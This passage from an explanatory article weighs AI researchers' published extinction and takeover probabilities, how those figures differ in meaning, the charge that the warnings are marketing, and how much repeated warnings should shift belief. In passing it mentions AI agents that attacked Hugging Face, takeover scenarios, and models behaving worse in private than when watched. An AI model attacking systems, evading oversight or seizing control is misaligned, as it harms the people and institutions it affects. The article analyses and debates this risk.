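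Irving and Amodei disagree mainly about what competitors would do if a company stopped. Stopping would achieve little if competitors quickly took its place, but it could slow everyone down if the leading company's example or discoveries keep competitors moving. Amodei himself accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

### What the percentages refer to

Several researchers have attached numbers to their warnings, but the numbers describe different events.

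| Person | Estimate | What might happen | Time span | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Everyone dies because of superintelligence | No date for the deaths; depends mostly on actions in the next few to 10 years | None given |
| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | None given | None given |
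| Dario Amodei | 25% | AI development goes "very, very badly" | None given | None given |
| Paul Christiano | About 50% | AI takes over | None given | People build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
| Paul Christiano | About 33% | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government exists | Within a year of November 2026 | No slowdown |

Amodei's figure comes from Mother Jones. Christiano gave his higher figure in a series of lectures, republished in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). His lower figure comes from a podcast that *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) summarises.

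Averaging these numbers or presenting them as a range would be wrong. Christiano's 33% is the chance that a dangerous system will exist, not that it will attack anyone. His 50% applies only if developers take no extra care. If, hypothetically, he gave a 40% chance to developers taking no extra care, and put the risk at 20% if they did take it, his overall estimate would be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 20% = 32%. Amodei's "very, very badly" might include a dictatorship or mass unemployment.

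News reports can make such statements sound stronger. Antena 3 headlined its article *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* with the claim that readers will most likely die in an accident caused by AI. Christiano had told his audience that this was the most likely scenario for most people in the room. If he meant the most likely single cause of death, the chance could still be well below half. For example, an AI accident at 30% would rank ahead of heart disease and cancer at 20% each. The same article reports that Hinton considers a 10% risk of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable", while the AI researcher Gary Marcus sees no credible way for extinction to happen soon.

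Forecasts with a date are more useful because people can check them. By September 2027 it should be clearer whether agents have become as capable as Amodei feared. Irving, by contrast, doesn't expect his own estimate to fall below 10% or rise above 90% before we know whether humanity survives. He may be right that the uncertainty will last, but a forecast like this gives others little chance to judge his accuracy.

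### Is it marketing?

Sceptics suspected a commercial motive from the start. In a May 2023 headline, the Los Angeles Times asked whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. A company that warns its product could end the world also implies that the product is extremely powerful. The warnings might also lead to complicated rules that large companies can afford to follow but new competitors can't. According to Gulf News, sceptics also argued that companies could play up distant dangers to pre-empt regulation aimed at nearer ones. Tim Wu, a former White House adviser, thought the comparison with nuclear weapons distracted from present harms.

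The charge is plausible for statements whose signers gave up nothing, such as the one-sentence statement of 2023. It explains Coxon's resignation poorly, because he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares and so no longer gains if the company's value rises. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company just as harshly. Reuters also reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors of possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" before selling its shares to the public. Such a warning is unlikely to attract buyers, though companies list even remote risks when they sell shares to protect themselves from lawsuits.

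Financial interests can also lead people to play down the danger. Executives who expect strict rules to reduce their profits have a reason to call them unnecessary. LeCun is developing an alternative to language models, so he benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. Non-profits that work on extinction risk attract more donations when people fear extinction. Everyone in this debate has interests, so it makes more sense to ask what each person lost by making their statement.

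Critics also see a contradiction in warning about a technology while building it. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, finds it paradoxical that some of the most aggressive developers of AI signed the extinction statement. But a company can sincerely fear a race and still join it if it thinks rivals will race anyway and be less careful. Coxon himself says Anthropic's leaders think this way. If every company reasons like this, they will all race even though each would prefer that nobody did.

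Other critics accept that the researchers are sincere but think they are mistaken. Klainerman argues that no AI system has come close to sustaining its own improvement without people. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many of the parts but can't get them to work together. He also doubts that a system trained to maximise a score could invent something like calculus, since nobody could have written a score for that in advance. His arguments are a serious challenge to the idea of a sudden explosion of intelligence, but they don't remove the risk of misalignment, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed no new scientific concepts to do it.

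The computer scientist Cal Newport is also unconvinced that language-model agents can become superintelligent. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that researchers' fears are really about one narrow kind of system, an agent with hacking tools that runs for days without safeguards or supervision. He says companies could stop developing such agents at almost no cost to their business, and he suspects they continue because their leaders have a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence.

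Newport is right that the danger depends on the tools and freedom people give an agent. His remedy may be harder to apply than he suggests, because customers want agents that work for long periods without supervision, and an agent that learns to repair software well also learns much of what it needs to attack software.

Optimists quoted by the Los Angeles Times point out that earlier predictions of doom, such as those about the Y2K computer bug, mostly didn't come true because people fixed the problems in time. This is a good reason not to assume the worst. But engineers fixed the Y2K bug because they took the warnings seriously, so the example doesn't support ignoring warnings.

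### How much one more warning adds

Public warnings are a poor guide to what a typical researcher thinks. People who write open letters look for signatories who agree with them, and Palisade chose interviewees who were willing to speak about the danger. In University College London's random-sample survey, only about 3% of answers named existential risk as the main worry.

Selection also limits how much additional warnings should change anyone's mind. Suppose an insider is three times as likely to speak out if the danger is real as if it isn't. Someone who starts with a 5% belief in the danger, or odds of 1 to 19, should move to odds of 3 to 19, or about 14%, after one warning. Ten independent warnings would multiply the odds by 3 ten times and make the danger almost certain. But researchers at the same company read the same internal documents and talk to one another in person and online,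 so the tenth warning may add almost nothing to the first.

How much a statement should count also depends on what the speaker knows. Insiders use models months before the public does and can see how quickly AI is speeding up their own work. This makes them better judges of how soon more powerful systems will arrive, but it gives them much less of an advantage in judging whether such systems would kill everyone, because nobody has seen that happen. Even Christiano, who has inside information, based much of his argument on publicly known incidents.

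The editors of Axios called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but urged members of Congress to take them seriously. If outside evaluators have the access that Amodei proposes and are free to publish, they could help by checking whether models behave as badly in private as some employees fear. Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators.
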